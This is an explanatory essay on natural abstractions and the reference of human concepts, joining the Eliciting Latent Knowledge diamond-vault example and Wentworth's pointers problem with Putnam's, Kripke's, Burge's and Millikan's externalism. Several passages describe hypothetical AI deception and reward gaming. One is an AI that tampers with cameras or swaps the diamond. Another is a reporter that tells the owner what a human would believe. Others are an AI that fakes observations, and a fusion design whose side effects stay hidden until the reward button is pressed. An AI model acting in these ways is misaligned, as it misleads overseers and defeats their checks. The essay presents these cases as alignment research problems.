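# Natural abstractions and the reference of human concepts: when latent-variable and externalist accounts agree

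## What question do the two accounts of human concepts answer?

A human concept such as *diamond*, *tree* or *happiness* is normally about some thing, kind or property, called its referent. Philosophers ask what determines a concept's referent. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, face the same question in practice, because an AI may describe the world in terms that no human uses and people will still want to ask it about diamonds and trees.

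Two accounts of human concepts bear on what the AI should answer. On the latent-variable account, a concept is a quantity in a person's internal model of the world and gets its content from its role in that model. Under semantic externalism, a concept's referent depends partly on the person's surroundings, history or community, and the person may be unable to describe that referent.

### The diamond in the vault

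The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. Someone keeps a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. The owner judges the predicted images, and the AI searches for actions predicted to lead to images the owner would approve of.

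Many of these action sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. One might foil a robbery, but another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted image would look just as good. Adding cameras helps only until some plan defeats those too, so the owner would like to ask, "Is the diamond still there?" Christiano and colleagues think that the predictor in some sense "knows" the answer, since it could hardly predict what a camera will show after elaborate tampering without accounting for the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check.

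To make the example precise, the report supposes that the owner and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Each net is a world model, which a person or an AI uses to predict and explain what it observes. Some variables are observables, which the agent can measure or sense directly, as the owner sees the video. Others are latent variables, which the agent infers from observables and uses to explain them. "Is the diamond in the room?" can be a latent variable, and so can the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the variables for the actions and the video so far to their known values, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and outputs the distribution for the next stretch of video. If the camera will show a diamond only because a robber has tampered with it, that joint distribution must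 reflect the tampering in some way. The report concedes that real neural networks are messier than this, but it seeks a method for getting honest answers that works at least in this simple case.

A world model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. The owner's ontology contains diamonds, robbers and rooms, but the predictor's may not. In the report's simplest illustration, the owner has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. A short procedure can compute the owner's variable from the predictor's by searching the positions for the diamond and checking which of the owner's regions it is in.

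This procedure is short because the two models already share the concept of a diamond. The predictor's variables can take the value "diamond", and the models differ only in how they record locations. If the variables' values were arrangements of quarks instead, the procedure would need a rule that sorts them into diamond and everything else, and an owner who knows no physics could not supply one. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the AI's world model does not use the concepts that humans use. Christiano and colleagues doubt that an AI will differ from people by thinking in terms of deeper physics. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction.

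### What would make the answer correct?

The reporter is the part of the system trained to answer the owner's questions from the AI's internal state. It could work in at least two ways. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the owner's variables and answers according to what the AI's world model represents as true. If the predictor's model has a robber walking away with the diamond while the camera shows a false picture, the direct translator answers "No". A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a human looking at them would believe, so in the same case it answers "Yes". The two give the same answers on cases that humans can judge for themselves, so training on such cases may not distinguish between them.

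The owner clearly wants the direct translator, but it is less clear what the translator should compute. It converts the predictor's variables into the owner's through a set of functions, and the report admits in a note that it has no precise way to specify these functions or even to explain why they should exist. The report offers the intuition that both world models predict well because each corresponds in some way to reality, so a correct translation would run from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the owner's model, but it does not define "corresponds". It doesn't need a definition for its own purposes, because it looks for training methods that fail unmistakably, and people can see that a diamond in a robber's pack is not in the vault without a theory of reference.

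The alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), treats the missing definition as the central problem in ELK and calls it a problem of semantics, of how to ascribe meaning. He also sees a difficulty in comparing a world model with the world itself, because this would require a description of the world that was not just another model, and it is unclear what that could be. In practice, Alice judges Bob's beliefs by comparing them with her own. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, leaves open whether to compare a model with the world or with another model. It asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world model, and what that correspondence even means.

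Defining *diamond* through observables does not avoid the question. The reference article *Ontology identification* explains that an AI that wanted pictures of diamonds could take control of its own webcam and show itself pictures. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article about a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make diamond, uses a more promising chemical definition, which counts carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This definition is precise, but the same question then arises for *carbon*.

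*Ontology identification* illustrates the problem with the example of programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. They build an AI whose goal depends on counting carbon atoms, which they assume are basic objects. But carbon atoms have parts, so the real universe has no such basic objects. A person with common sense would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons and would keep counting them, but *Ontology identification* does not propose a formula for that step. People had a concept of diamond before anyone had heard of protons, so knowing the chemical definition cannot be what made their concept a concept of diamond.

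### Two answers

According to the latent-variable account, *diamond* is a latent variable in the owner's world model. The owner infers its value from evidence such as a glint, a scratch on glass or a jeweller's word, and uses it to explain why the stone looks the same today as yesterday. In the AI's richer model, "diamond" refers to whatever function of the AI's variables fills that role. Christiano and colleagues sketch a search of roughly this kind for a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks. The human specifies only that diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and appears in the earth's mantle, and the search looks for a function consistent with what the human already knows. Wentworth argues that people care about the true values of their latent variables and not about their own estimates, so the owner wants the diamond to be there, not merely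 to think it is. A latent variable may also have no referent. Someone can value the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model of the world fills that role.

Semantic externalists hold that *diamond* refers to the stuff that people's use of the concept has actually connected them to: the stones that miners dug up, jewellers cut, and parents pointed to when they taught the word. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), writing about the words that language models produce, summarise the tradition as holding that reference depends on having the right kind of natural history with the referent, and does not require particular beliefs about it or experiences with it. On this view, "diamond" picks out whatever represents that stuff inside the AI's model, however badly the owner would describe it. The classic statement is Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), in which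 he imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where speakers with the same ideas as ours refer to a different substance. Middlebury's *What is the meaning of “meaning”?* explains that Putnam also gave most words a component inside the head, the "stereotype", besides the things outside it to which the word applies.

The human simulator fails on both accounts, because a convincing picture doesn't make it true that the diamond is there. The accounts differ over what counts as a mistranslation. An externalist will reject a translation that picks out something other than the stuff people have been dealing with, even if it fits everything the owner believes about diamonds. Someone who holds the latent-variable account has to say instead how much of the owner's model belongs to the role.

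Semantic internalism is the view that what people mean depends on how they use words as individuals. In the New Statesman (2025), the philosopher Sarah Sawyer illustrates it with two people, one who thinks that all cats have fur and one who knows that some are hairless. On the internalist view they mean different things by "cat", so when a hairless cat runs past and they seem to disagree about what it is, they are only talking about different things. If every belief about diamonds belonged to the role of *diamond*, the latent-variable account would have the same consequence, and the owner and the AI, who believe very different things about diamonds, could not share the concept. The role therefore has to include less, so that two different models can both contain it. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, which works within the latent-variable approach, names two central challenges,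 which are to characterise the mental content that a sentence expresses and to establish when, how and to what extent two separate models can agree on that content.

### The conditional claim

There is some reason to expect that the two accounts will usually pick out the same things. Wentworth observes that the concept *tree* points to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth. An alien or an AI with a radically different world model could recognise the pattern as well, because examining one tree probably yields information about other trees. A summary of part of the world that many different accurate learners would come to use is a natural abstraction, and convergence is the claim that different accurate world models come to contain the same abstractions. This suggests a conditional claim about the two accounts:

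*If human latent variables track abstractions that any accurate world model would also contain, then the latent-variable account and semantic externalism agree about what human concepts refer to in ordinary cases, and part only at the edges.*

In the vault example, the owner's variable *diamond* tracks a real regularity, a sort of stone whose samples share a structure and therefore behave alike. Miners and jewellers have been handling samples of the same sort. If convergence holds, a predictor that accurately forecasts what happens to such stones will represent this regularity too. Searching the predictor for whatever plays the role of the owner's variable will then find the same representation as searching it for whatever represents the jewellers' stones, so a direct translator has the same task on either account.

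All of this depends on the condition, which may fail on the AI's side. Under a messy mismatch, the predictor may contain nothing that plays the role *diamond* plays for the owner, even though the owner's word still refers to the stones on an externalist account. The condition may also fail on the human side. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame the flu on miasma and question an AI that knows about viruses. When ten guests fall ill after a party, something real explains the pattern, and the authors would like the AI to report that miasma was present. They add that the human model of miasma is too poor to support unambiguous statements, and they would not count a wrong answer about it as a failure of a training method.

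Even where the "if" holds, the two accounts can agree on every stone that anyone has ever handled and still disagree about a new one. Suppose the thief leaves behind a stone of some unknown substance that passes every test in the owner's world model. It fills the role of a diamond in that model, so the latent-variable account gives some reason to call it one. An externalist will say that it is not a diamond, because it is not the stuff that people have been mining and cutting.

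Other cases are hard for both accounts. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and *Ontology identification* raises the question of whether a diamond-making AI that had just learned about neutrons should count carbon-14 as carbon. The definition in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* does count it, because the person writing the definition chose to allow any number of neutrons. An owner who has never heard of neutrons has no belief that settles the question, and it is not obvious that the history of the diamond trade settles it either.

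The owner's question is also about one particular stone. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its atoms one at a time, over many years, with new carbon atoms. After the quick swap, "No" is the right answer on either account, provided the fake is an ordinary one. After the slow replacement, the pedestal certainly still holds diamond, but a theory of what *diamond* refers to does not determine whether it is the owner's diamond.

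## What does it mean to say that human concepts are latent variables?

The latent-variable account places *diamond* inside the owner's world model, but the owner wants a real diamond in a real vault. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* examines this tension by replacing the person with a much simpler agent whose beliefs and wishes Wentworth can write down exactly. It finds that even for this agent, it is hard to say what an AI should try to bring about.

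### An idealised person

The agent's world model is a Bayes net over variables X = (X₁, X₂, …), with arrows that run from causes to effects. A utility function u gives every possible combination of their values a number, which is higher the better the agent likes it. The agent then picks the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Here A is the variable for the agent's action, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The "do" means that the agent sets A rather than observing its value. For example, someone can learn about the weather by seeing a barometer's needle at "fair", but can't improve the weather by pushing the needle there.

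Wentworth's key assumption is that most of these variables are latent. A person observes light and sound directly, and infers trees, rocks and cars from them. Atoms are latent too, since even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. People's wishes are mostly about things they infer, so the inputs to u are mostly latent variables.

A model of the whole world would not fit in a person's head, so Wentworth borrows the idea of lazy evaluation from programming. A program can define an infinite list by a rule for producing its items and compute only the items it needs. A person can likewise store rules for generating parts of a world model and work out a part only when a question requires it. One template for a human being, filled in with different details, can be used for everybody. The model therefore covers the happiness of a stranger in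 Mumbai, even if the person holding the model never thinks about that stranger.

The agent can also evaluate its utility function lazily. Suppose that u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, with one term for each person's happiness, and that a decision affects only the third person. The other terms are the same whatever the agent does, so it only needs to compare f(X₃) under each option. In a comment on Demski's sequel to *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth adds that people probably never evaluate their values in full, and instead only compare actions whose consequences differ in fairly simple ways.

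### The value of a variable and the estimate of it

Let L be a latent variable, O the observables, and o what the agent has observed. The agent's estimate of L is E[L | O = o]. Changing what the agent sees can change this estimate without changing the value of L. Similarly, the utility u(X) can differ from the agent's estimate of it, E[u(X) | O = o].

Wentworth's example is an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world there is a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it. To use invented numbers, let G be 1 if there is a genocide and 0 otherwise, let u = −1000 × G, and suppose the person puts the chance of an unseen genocide at one in a thousand.

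| World | What the pictures show | Utility, u | Person's estimate of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| No genocide | Nothing unusual | 0 | −1 |
| Hidden genocide | Nothing unusual | −1000 | −1 |
| Reported genocide | Mass graves on the news | −1000 | Close to −1000 |

The person ranks the first two worlds equally and the third far below them. An AI that learns from such rankings may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

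The AI could ask the person to rank its actions instead of pictures, but people cannot trace all the effects of an AI's actions and may be wrong about the ones they do trace. Some actions may not fit into their world models at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

Wentworth argues that people care about a latent variable's value rather than their estimate of it by appealing to cases in which they will never learn the value. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, without expecting to find out. Customers who pay to have their names etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system care whether the names are on it, though they might never discover that someone had left them off.

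One commenter disagrees, saying they want their friends to be truly happy only because an illusion would eventually break and upset them. On this view, people care about their present and future estimates, and about the truth only as a means. That may explain some of people's concern for their friends, but it does not explain the plaque, where nobody expects the illusion to break. Another commenter points out that people who claim to value the happiness of distant strangers give them very little money. That is some evidence of how much they care, but it cannot show whether they care about the strangers' happiness or about their own impression of it.

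Wentworth has an argument that no choices could show this. Define a second utility function that averages the latent variables away:

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | O = o, do(A = a)]

For every action a, the average of u′ over everything the agent might observe equals the average of u. An agent that cares only about observations and actions, as u′ describes, will therefore make the same choices as the original agent. This equivalence depends on the agent's beliefs about how observations relate to the rest of the world. If an AI can fake observations in ways those beliefs do not allow for, it can score well on u′ while doing badly on u. The vault's owner faces this danger with the camera.

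### When does a latent variable have a true value?

The argument so far has assumed that something fixes the value of L. The camera's picture fixes the value of an observable, so a model that predicted a different picture was wrong. We cannot check a latent variable this way. A world model assigns probabilities to combinations of O and L, but we observe only o. A second model with quite different latent variables might assign the same probabilities to every possible observation. No observation could then favour one model over the other, and the second model would not contain L.

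Wentworth calls it a "type error" to talk of a person's values "actually being satisfied" outside the person's model, because the inputs to the utility function u belong to the model, and the world as physics describes it may contain no such things. Yet the person wants strangers to be happy in fact, not just according to a model. To the person, latent variables seem to be things in the world that one can learn about. Wentworth takes both intuitions seriously, and the pointers problem is how to reconcile them.

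The happiness of ghosts is a severe case of this problem, because nothing outside the believer's model gives that variable a value. Several commenters see no difficulty, since ghosts that do not exist cannot be unhappy. Demski answers with a stronger version of the example, in which someone explains the importance of honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what their ancestors' ghosts want. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person would not know how to live and would not trust their first reactions. They would need help working out how to revise their values.

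*Tree* differs from *ghost* because a model predicts worse without it. In a world without ghosts, a model can drop its ghost variable and predict observations just as well, but a model with nothing corresponding to *tree* cannot use what it learned from one oak to predict the next. This is why Wentworth expects that even an alien could find the pattern.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay by a newcomer to this research, describes such concepts as binding to reality. A person whose concept *tree* binds to reality can recognise new trees and predict their properties without remembering every tree they have seen. But the essay criticises Wentworth and his collaborator for mostly discussing examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter more in debates about human values.

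Demski's example of depression is a harder case than ghosts or trees. People talk as if depression were one hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists think the symptoms cause and reinforce one another. A model with a hidden condition can be much simpler. For five symptoms that are each present or absent, a table of probabilities for every combination needs 31 independent numbers. If the symptoms are independent of one another given whether the person is depressed, the model needs only 11 numbers, one for how common depression is and two for each symptom. A brain with limited memory might well adopt the hidden variable for this reason alone. But people then come to care about depression itself and want it to end. Demski distinguishes between latent variables as practical tools and latent variables as commitments about what exists. A variable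 can be an excellent tool even if the single condition it seems to describe doesn't exist.

### Which model should the AI use?

An AI that wants to help the person faces a dilemma. If it uses the person's world model, it has all the variables the person cares about, but it predicts badly wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own more accurate model, some of those variables may be missing. Better engineering of the AI's model would not remove the dilemma, because the problem comes from the human's model, which AI designers do not choose.

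Suppose that an AI understands all the links between the symptoms of depression but has no variable for depression. Demski does not want it to adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured, nor to fall back on the crude human model and treat people less well than it could. He suggests starting from what the person would regard as good evidence. Someone can believe that a psychiatrist with a long record of successful research judges depression better than they do, even though the psychiatrist thinks about it in unfamiliar terms. In the person's own model, the psychiatrist's estimate then tracks the true value of *depression* more closely than the person's does. So Demski proposes that an AI should pursue human values using models that, according to human beliefs, track what people care about. The AI's estimate has to match the true value, because an AI that aimed only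 to make its estimate and the person's agree could do so by deceiving the person.

Wentworth accepts that something like this is necessary at some level, but he and Demski disagree about translation between models. In a comment on the original post, Demski argues that the person has no reason to want a general method for matching one model's variables to another's. He thinks the AI should start from the person's beliefs as well as their utility function. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person does not trust this belief, the person has reason to distrust the AI's plans even if it has their values exactly right. If the person has good grounds for trusting the AI's model, an AI that starts from the person's beliefs will trust that model too. Demski concedes that actual human beliefs are a poor starting point, so he means the beliefs the person would endorse on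 reflection.

Wentworth replies that a general method of matching variables probably exists, provided it can report a failure when there is no match, as with ghosts. He expects failures to be fairly rare if he is right that different minds converge on the same natural abstractions.

Other commenters doubt that there is much of a problem to solve. One argues that a highly capable AI will presumably understand English, so people can pick out the right variables just by saying what they mean. Wentworth answers that even if the right variables exist somewhere in the AI, its trainers must still be able to direct its training at them. Suppose they train an AI to get a button pressed, and promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still give them a design with side effects that they will not notice until they have pressed the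 button. A later commenter says that GPT-4 can already work out what someone means by a request to pass the butter. That is some evidence that GPT-4 has a usable match for *butter*. But anyone can see whether the butter has arrived, so the example does not test cases where a variable's value differs from people's estimate of it.

### A person who is still learning

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls its question important but not especially new. She finds it very similar to the "ontological crisis" Peter de Blanc described, in which a single agent changes its own ontology. Her main criticism is that Wentworth's agent does not learn. She argues that real people have no fixed world model, or if they do, it is best seen as a prior, a set of hypotheses whose initial probabilities change with experience. Such a person's utility function has to make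 sense under every hypothesis, including those that turn out to be true.

Kosoy sketches a way to achieve this. The agent begins with a coarse model of the world, which she calls the ontological model, and a reward function r that scores each state in that model. Every hypothesis has its own states, which are usually more detailed, and a map ι from them to the coarse states. The reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). For example, if the coarse model contains happy and unhappy people, one hypothesis might describe people as collections of cells and another as collections of atoms, and each would include a rule for which collections count as happy. The agent can then switch from one hypothesis to the other and keep the same reward function.

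For such different hypotheses to all fit the coarse model, it must leave a great deal open. Kosoy therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, which she explained in an AXRP podcast interview (2021). The framework is meant for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe. In her sketch, the coarse model gives a set of probability distributions for what may happen next, while an ordinary model would give only one.

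This answers part of Wentworth's question, because it gives latent variables a meaning that stays the same when the agent's theory changes. But the coarse model never changes. If every state in it included ghosts, no hypothesis without ghosts could fit it, and the agent could never learn that ghosts don't exist. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent can be expected to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ on the latent variables, and so on the reward.

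She agrees with Demski that an AI should take over the person's prior as well as their utility function. She then asks how an AI with the same prior could do better than the person, if the person already acts almost optimally given that prior. She answers that the AI can observe and do different things. In particular, it can run programs on a computer, which in effect gives it more hypotheses to consider than the person has.

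### How closely do people resemble the idealised agent?

The idealisation fits fairly well with several psychological theories of concepts. Prototype theories hold that people represent a category by its typical features, which explains why they judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. A latent variable *bird* that makes flying and singing likely, but not certain, produces the same pattern. Theory-based accounts hold that a concept gets its content from a person's beliefs about causes, and a causal graph can represent many such beliefs. Probabilistic accounts come closest to Wentworth's, since some of them treat concepts as parts of programs that simulate the world, much like his rules for generating parts of a model on demand.

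The utility function is harder to defend. A commenter on Demski's sequel objects that people do not have utility functions. Demski argues against a sharp division between values and beliefs. A philosophy paper, *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, asks how far an agent's caring can be separated, even in principle, from how the agent divides up the possibilities. If the two cannot be separated, an AI could not simply extract a person's utility function and combine it with better beliefs.

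Another commenter on the original post doubts that people have a unique set of true values. He compares values to fractions that approximate π. 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, but neither is *the* true approximation. Different descriptions of a person likewise attribute different values to them. Wentworth responds with the example of a robot that he has programmed with a utility function. An engineer who studied its circuits might attribute other goals to it, but the phrase "the utility function I hard-coded" would still refer to one specific thing. This shows that a phrase can be unambiguous even when many descriptions are possible. The example is less convincing about people, because nobody programmed a utility function into them for the phrase "human values" to refer to.

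The account of concepts needs a way to tell which of a person's beliefs make a variable count as a particular concept, though it does not need a utility function. In experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil, children heard about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Younger children tended to call it a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. The older children would have struggled to say what made it a raccoon, but they did not think its appearance determined what it was.

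## What does semantic externalism say a concept refers to?

Semantic externalists think that many adult concepts work the way *raccoon* did for Keil's older children. *Raccoon*, *water* and *diamond* refer to natural kinds, which are classes whose members share an underlying nature that explains their common properties. People can have these concepts without knowing what that nature is. Externalists have to explain what connects a concept to the right kind if nothing in the person's head describes it. They have proposed several mechanisms, which sometimes imply different referents for the same concept.

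### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam challenges two assumptions that philosophers had long held together: that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both hold, a word must have the same extension for any two people in the same psychological state. Putnam means "narrow" psychological states, which do not require anything outside the person to exist. Being jealous of a rival, in the ordinary sense, is not narrow, because it requires the rival to exist.

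Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures XYZ looks, tastes and behaves like water, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water". The year is 1750, and chemists on both planets have yet to discover the composition of their own liquid. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. The argument then runs:

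1. Oscar and his counterpart are in the same narrow psychological state when they use the word "water".
2. Oscar's word is true of H₂O and not of XYZ, while his counterpart's word is true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
3. So a person's narrow psychological state does not determine the extension of that person's words.

Human bodies consist largely of H₂O, so Oscar could not have an exact physical duplicate on a planet without any. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this flaw. Suppose that only metallurgists can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, and that people on Twin Earth make their pans from molybdenum and call it "aluminium". Two shoppers who know no metallurgy, one on each planet, could think exactly alike, but their word "aluminium" would still refer to different metals.

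The second premise is more controversial. Someone could say that in 1750 "water" applied to anything sufficiently watery, including XYZ, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam answers by considering how people teach the word. A speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The speaker also assumes that the glass contains what other people usually call water, and would take the definition back if the glass turned out to contain gin. It may take an indefinite amount of research to establish whether two samples are the same liquid. On this view, an English traveller who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken, even though no one could have detected the mistake for another fifty years or so.

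Putnam supports this with a piece of metal that would have passed every test for gold in Archimedes' day but that modern chemists can tell from gold. He holds that neither Archimedes' Greek word for gold nor the English word ever referred to this metal. If someone had shown Archimedes that it separated into two metals when melted, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, and on hearing about its structure he would have agreed that it wasn't. Psychologists have since tested this claim about how speakers would react to evidence. The claim also means that speakers' intentions help fix reference in Putnam's theory. Speakers intend their word to apply to whatever shares the hidden structure of the samples, even though they don't know what that structure is.

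Putnam makes the intention precise by distinguishing two ways of taking the definition. Imagine another possible world W, in which the glass contains XYZ.

- In every world W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in W*.
- In every world W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass *in the actual world*.

The first would make XYZ water in that world. Putnam thinks speakers intend the second, which makes "water" what the philosopher Saul Kripke calls a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world. Once chemists have found that water is H₂O, they can describe a world with lakes of XYZ, but not a world in which water is XYZ. (Two-dimensional semantics keeps both readings, as two parts of a word's meaning.)

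Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, explains how the philosopher Tyler Burge extended this argument from words to thoughts. When Oscar sincerely says "Water is wet", he expresses a belief about water. His counterpart makes the same sounds but expresses a belief about XYZ. It is hard to see how the counterpart could have acquired the concept *water*, since nobody on his planet has ever come across H₂O or even thought of it. If this is right, two people could have identical world models, and the same latent variable could refer to different things in each.

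### Baptisms and chains

Most people who talk about Archimedes' gold have never pointed at a sample and named it; they learned the word from someone else. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) gives an account of how a word keeps its reference as speakers pass it on, starting with people's names.

Kripke argues against the view that a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. The only thing many people have heard about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The view implies that these people would then be referring to Schmidt when they said "Gödel", and Kripke thinks they plainly would not be. In a real case, many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms, which Dedekind discovered first, but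 they don't refer to Dedekind when they say "Peano". Other speakers believe too little about a name's bearer to pick out anyone. Someone who can only describe Feynman as "a physicist or something" is still talking about Feynman.

A defender of descriptions could amend the description to "the man to whom most people attribute the proof". Kripke replies with a variation on the Peano case. Suppose most people have learned that the axioms were Dedekind's, but one speaker has not. The amended description would then make this speaker's "Peano" refer to Dedekind.

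Kripke instead offers what he calls a rough statement of a theory. Someone first names a thing in an "initial baptism", and the name then passes from person to person. *Kripke's theory of reference*, a lecture handout, quotes his remark that a speaker at the far end of this chain can refer to Feynman without remembering where they heard of him. Each person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who gives the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark because they like the sound doesn't have this intention, so they start a new chain.

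Kripke gives the same account of terms for species and substances. People baptise gold as the substance that makes up those items over there, or almost all of them. "Almost all" allows for a few of the items being something else. Later speakers refer to gold because their use of the word descends from the baptism, whatever they believe about gold.

Kripke also allows baptism by description, which would let someone have a concept of a natural kind without any causal contact with it. Leverrier could have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. Ball points out that the chain behind a word therefore has to lead back to its baptism, but not necessarily to the thing itself. He defines "julius" as the first natural kind that scientists will synthesise next year, which no speaker has encountered. Some philosophers would not count *julius*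 as a proper natural-kind concept. Kim Sterelny, for example, requires users of a kind term to know something about what the kind does and to have some ability to recognise it, which puts a little of the descriptive content back into the speaker's head.

### Experts and communities

Putnam cannot tell an elm from a beech. He thinks of both as common deciduous trees, but his word "elm" refers only to elms. He explains this by the division of linguistic labour. Jewellers sell gold rings, customers wear them, and a few people know how to test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone else can use the word "gold" because they can rely on those few. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

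The elm example is in some ways harder for the latent-variable account than Twin Earth. For Twin Earth, a defender of the account could say that a variable refers to whatever usually causes the evidence for it, which is H₂O for Oscar and XYZ for his counterpart. This answer may not distinguish Putnam's variables for *elm* and *beech*, which differ only in their connections to the two words, because he may have seen plenty of both trees without knowing which was which. The defender could add "what botanists call an elm" to the variable's role, although Kripke's Peano case suggests that such descriptions can go wrong too. Alternatively, the role could be defined within the whole community's world model, which contains the tests that Putnam lacks.

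Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that people's community helps determine what they think as well as what their words refer to. In his example, a man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is more painful in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

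Burge then imagines that the man's body, experiences and verbal habits had all been the same up to that appointment, but that doctors and dictionaries had used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that the man would then have had no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody around him would have had a word for it that he could have picked up. His beliefs would have been about the wider group of ailments. Since the two cases differ only in how other people use a word, what someone believes depends partly on other people.

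Water's actual composition determined what Oscar's word "water" referred to, since in 1750 there were no experts on that composition for him to defer to. Burge's arthritis argument needs only a convention about where to apply the word, not a hidden structure that distinguishes the man's joints from his thigh. The example therefore extends externalism well beyond natural kinds, to any concept that people can use while only half understanding it.

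An individualist can reply that the man had his own concept, which covered thighs, and that his belief was true. This reply fits badly with his giving up the belief when the doctor corrected him, since he could have said that they were merely using the word differently. But his readiness to accept correction is a fact about his own psychology, so an individualist may still try to explain the case by his psychology alone. The philosopher Michael McKinsey finds Burge's descriptions of the two situations plausible but questions whether they show that the contents of beliefs depend on the believer's community.

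### What a representation is for

Accounts based on causal chains and deference to experts presuppose language, but animals presumably represent food and predators without it. A natural suggestion is that a representation refers to whatever reliably causes it. Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, describes a problem with this, which is that a cat on a dark night can make someone think *dog*. If *dog* referred to everything that caused it, it would refer to cats on dark nights as well as to dogs, and thinking *dog* on seeing such a cat would not be a mistake.

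The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids this result with teleosemantics, the theory that a representation's content depends on its biological function. On her definition, a mechanism has the function of doing F if earlier instances did F and this helps explain why the organisms that had it reproduced. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Similarly, if the mechanism behind someone's *dog* concept has the function of representing dogs, then *dog* refers to dogs no matter how often cats trigger it.

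Functions of this kind seem to suit *dog* better than *helium* or *electron*, since the ability to represent helium did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. Burnston argues that Millikan's theory leaves the content of such concepts indeterminate, since it does not settle whether *helium* is directly about the gas or has the content of some description of it. A physicist's intentions might settle the matter, but the theory cannot take them for granted, because it is meant to explain intentions and the like in terms of functions.

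Demski, who sees ELK as a problem about meaning, has adopted a broader version of teleosemantics, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. That process can be natural selection, a person choosing words carefully, or a community correcting how its members use them.

Demski thinks this explains why a map is about a city and the city is not about the map. The mapmaker altered the map until it fitted the city, and did not alter the city. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, cannot explain the difference alone because it is the same in both directions. The mapmaker's thoughts also have meanings that need explaining, but Demski answers that this regress can stop, because some optimisation, such as natural selection, doesn't require a mind.

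Lies are harder for Demski to account for, because a liar chooses words for their effect on the listener, not their accuracy. He responds by separating what a speaker is trying to achieve from what the community has optimised the word to mean. This brings his theory close to Burge's for public words.

### Which kind does a sample belong to?

A speaker who points at a glass of water is also pointing at a liquid, at some H₂O and at a hydrogen compound. The speaker is in causal contact with all of these kinds, so that contact alone cannot determine which one the speaker has named. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as", because the speaker must somehow name the sample *as* water and not *as* a liquid.

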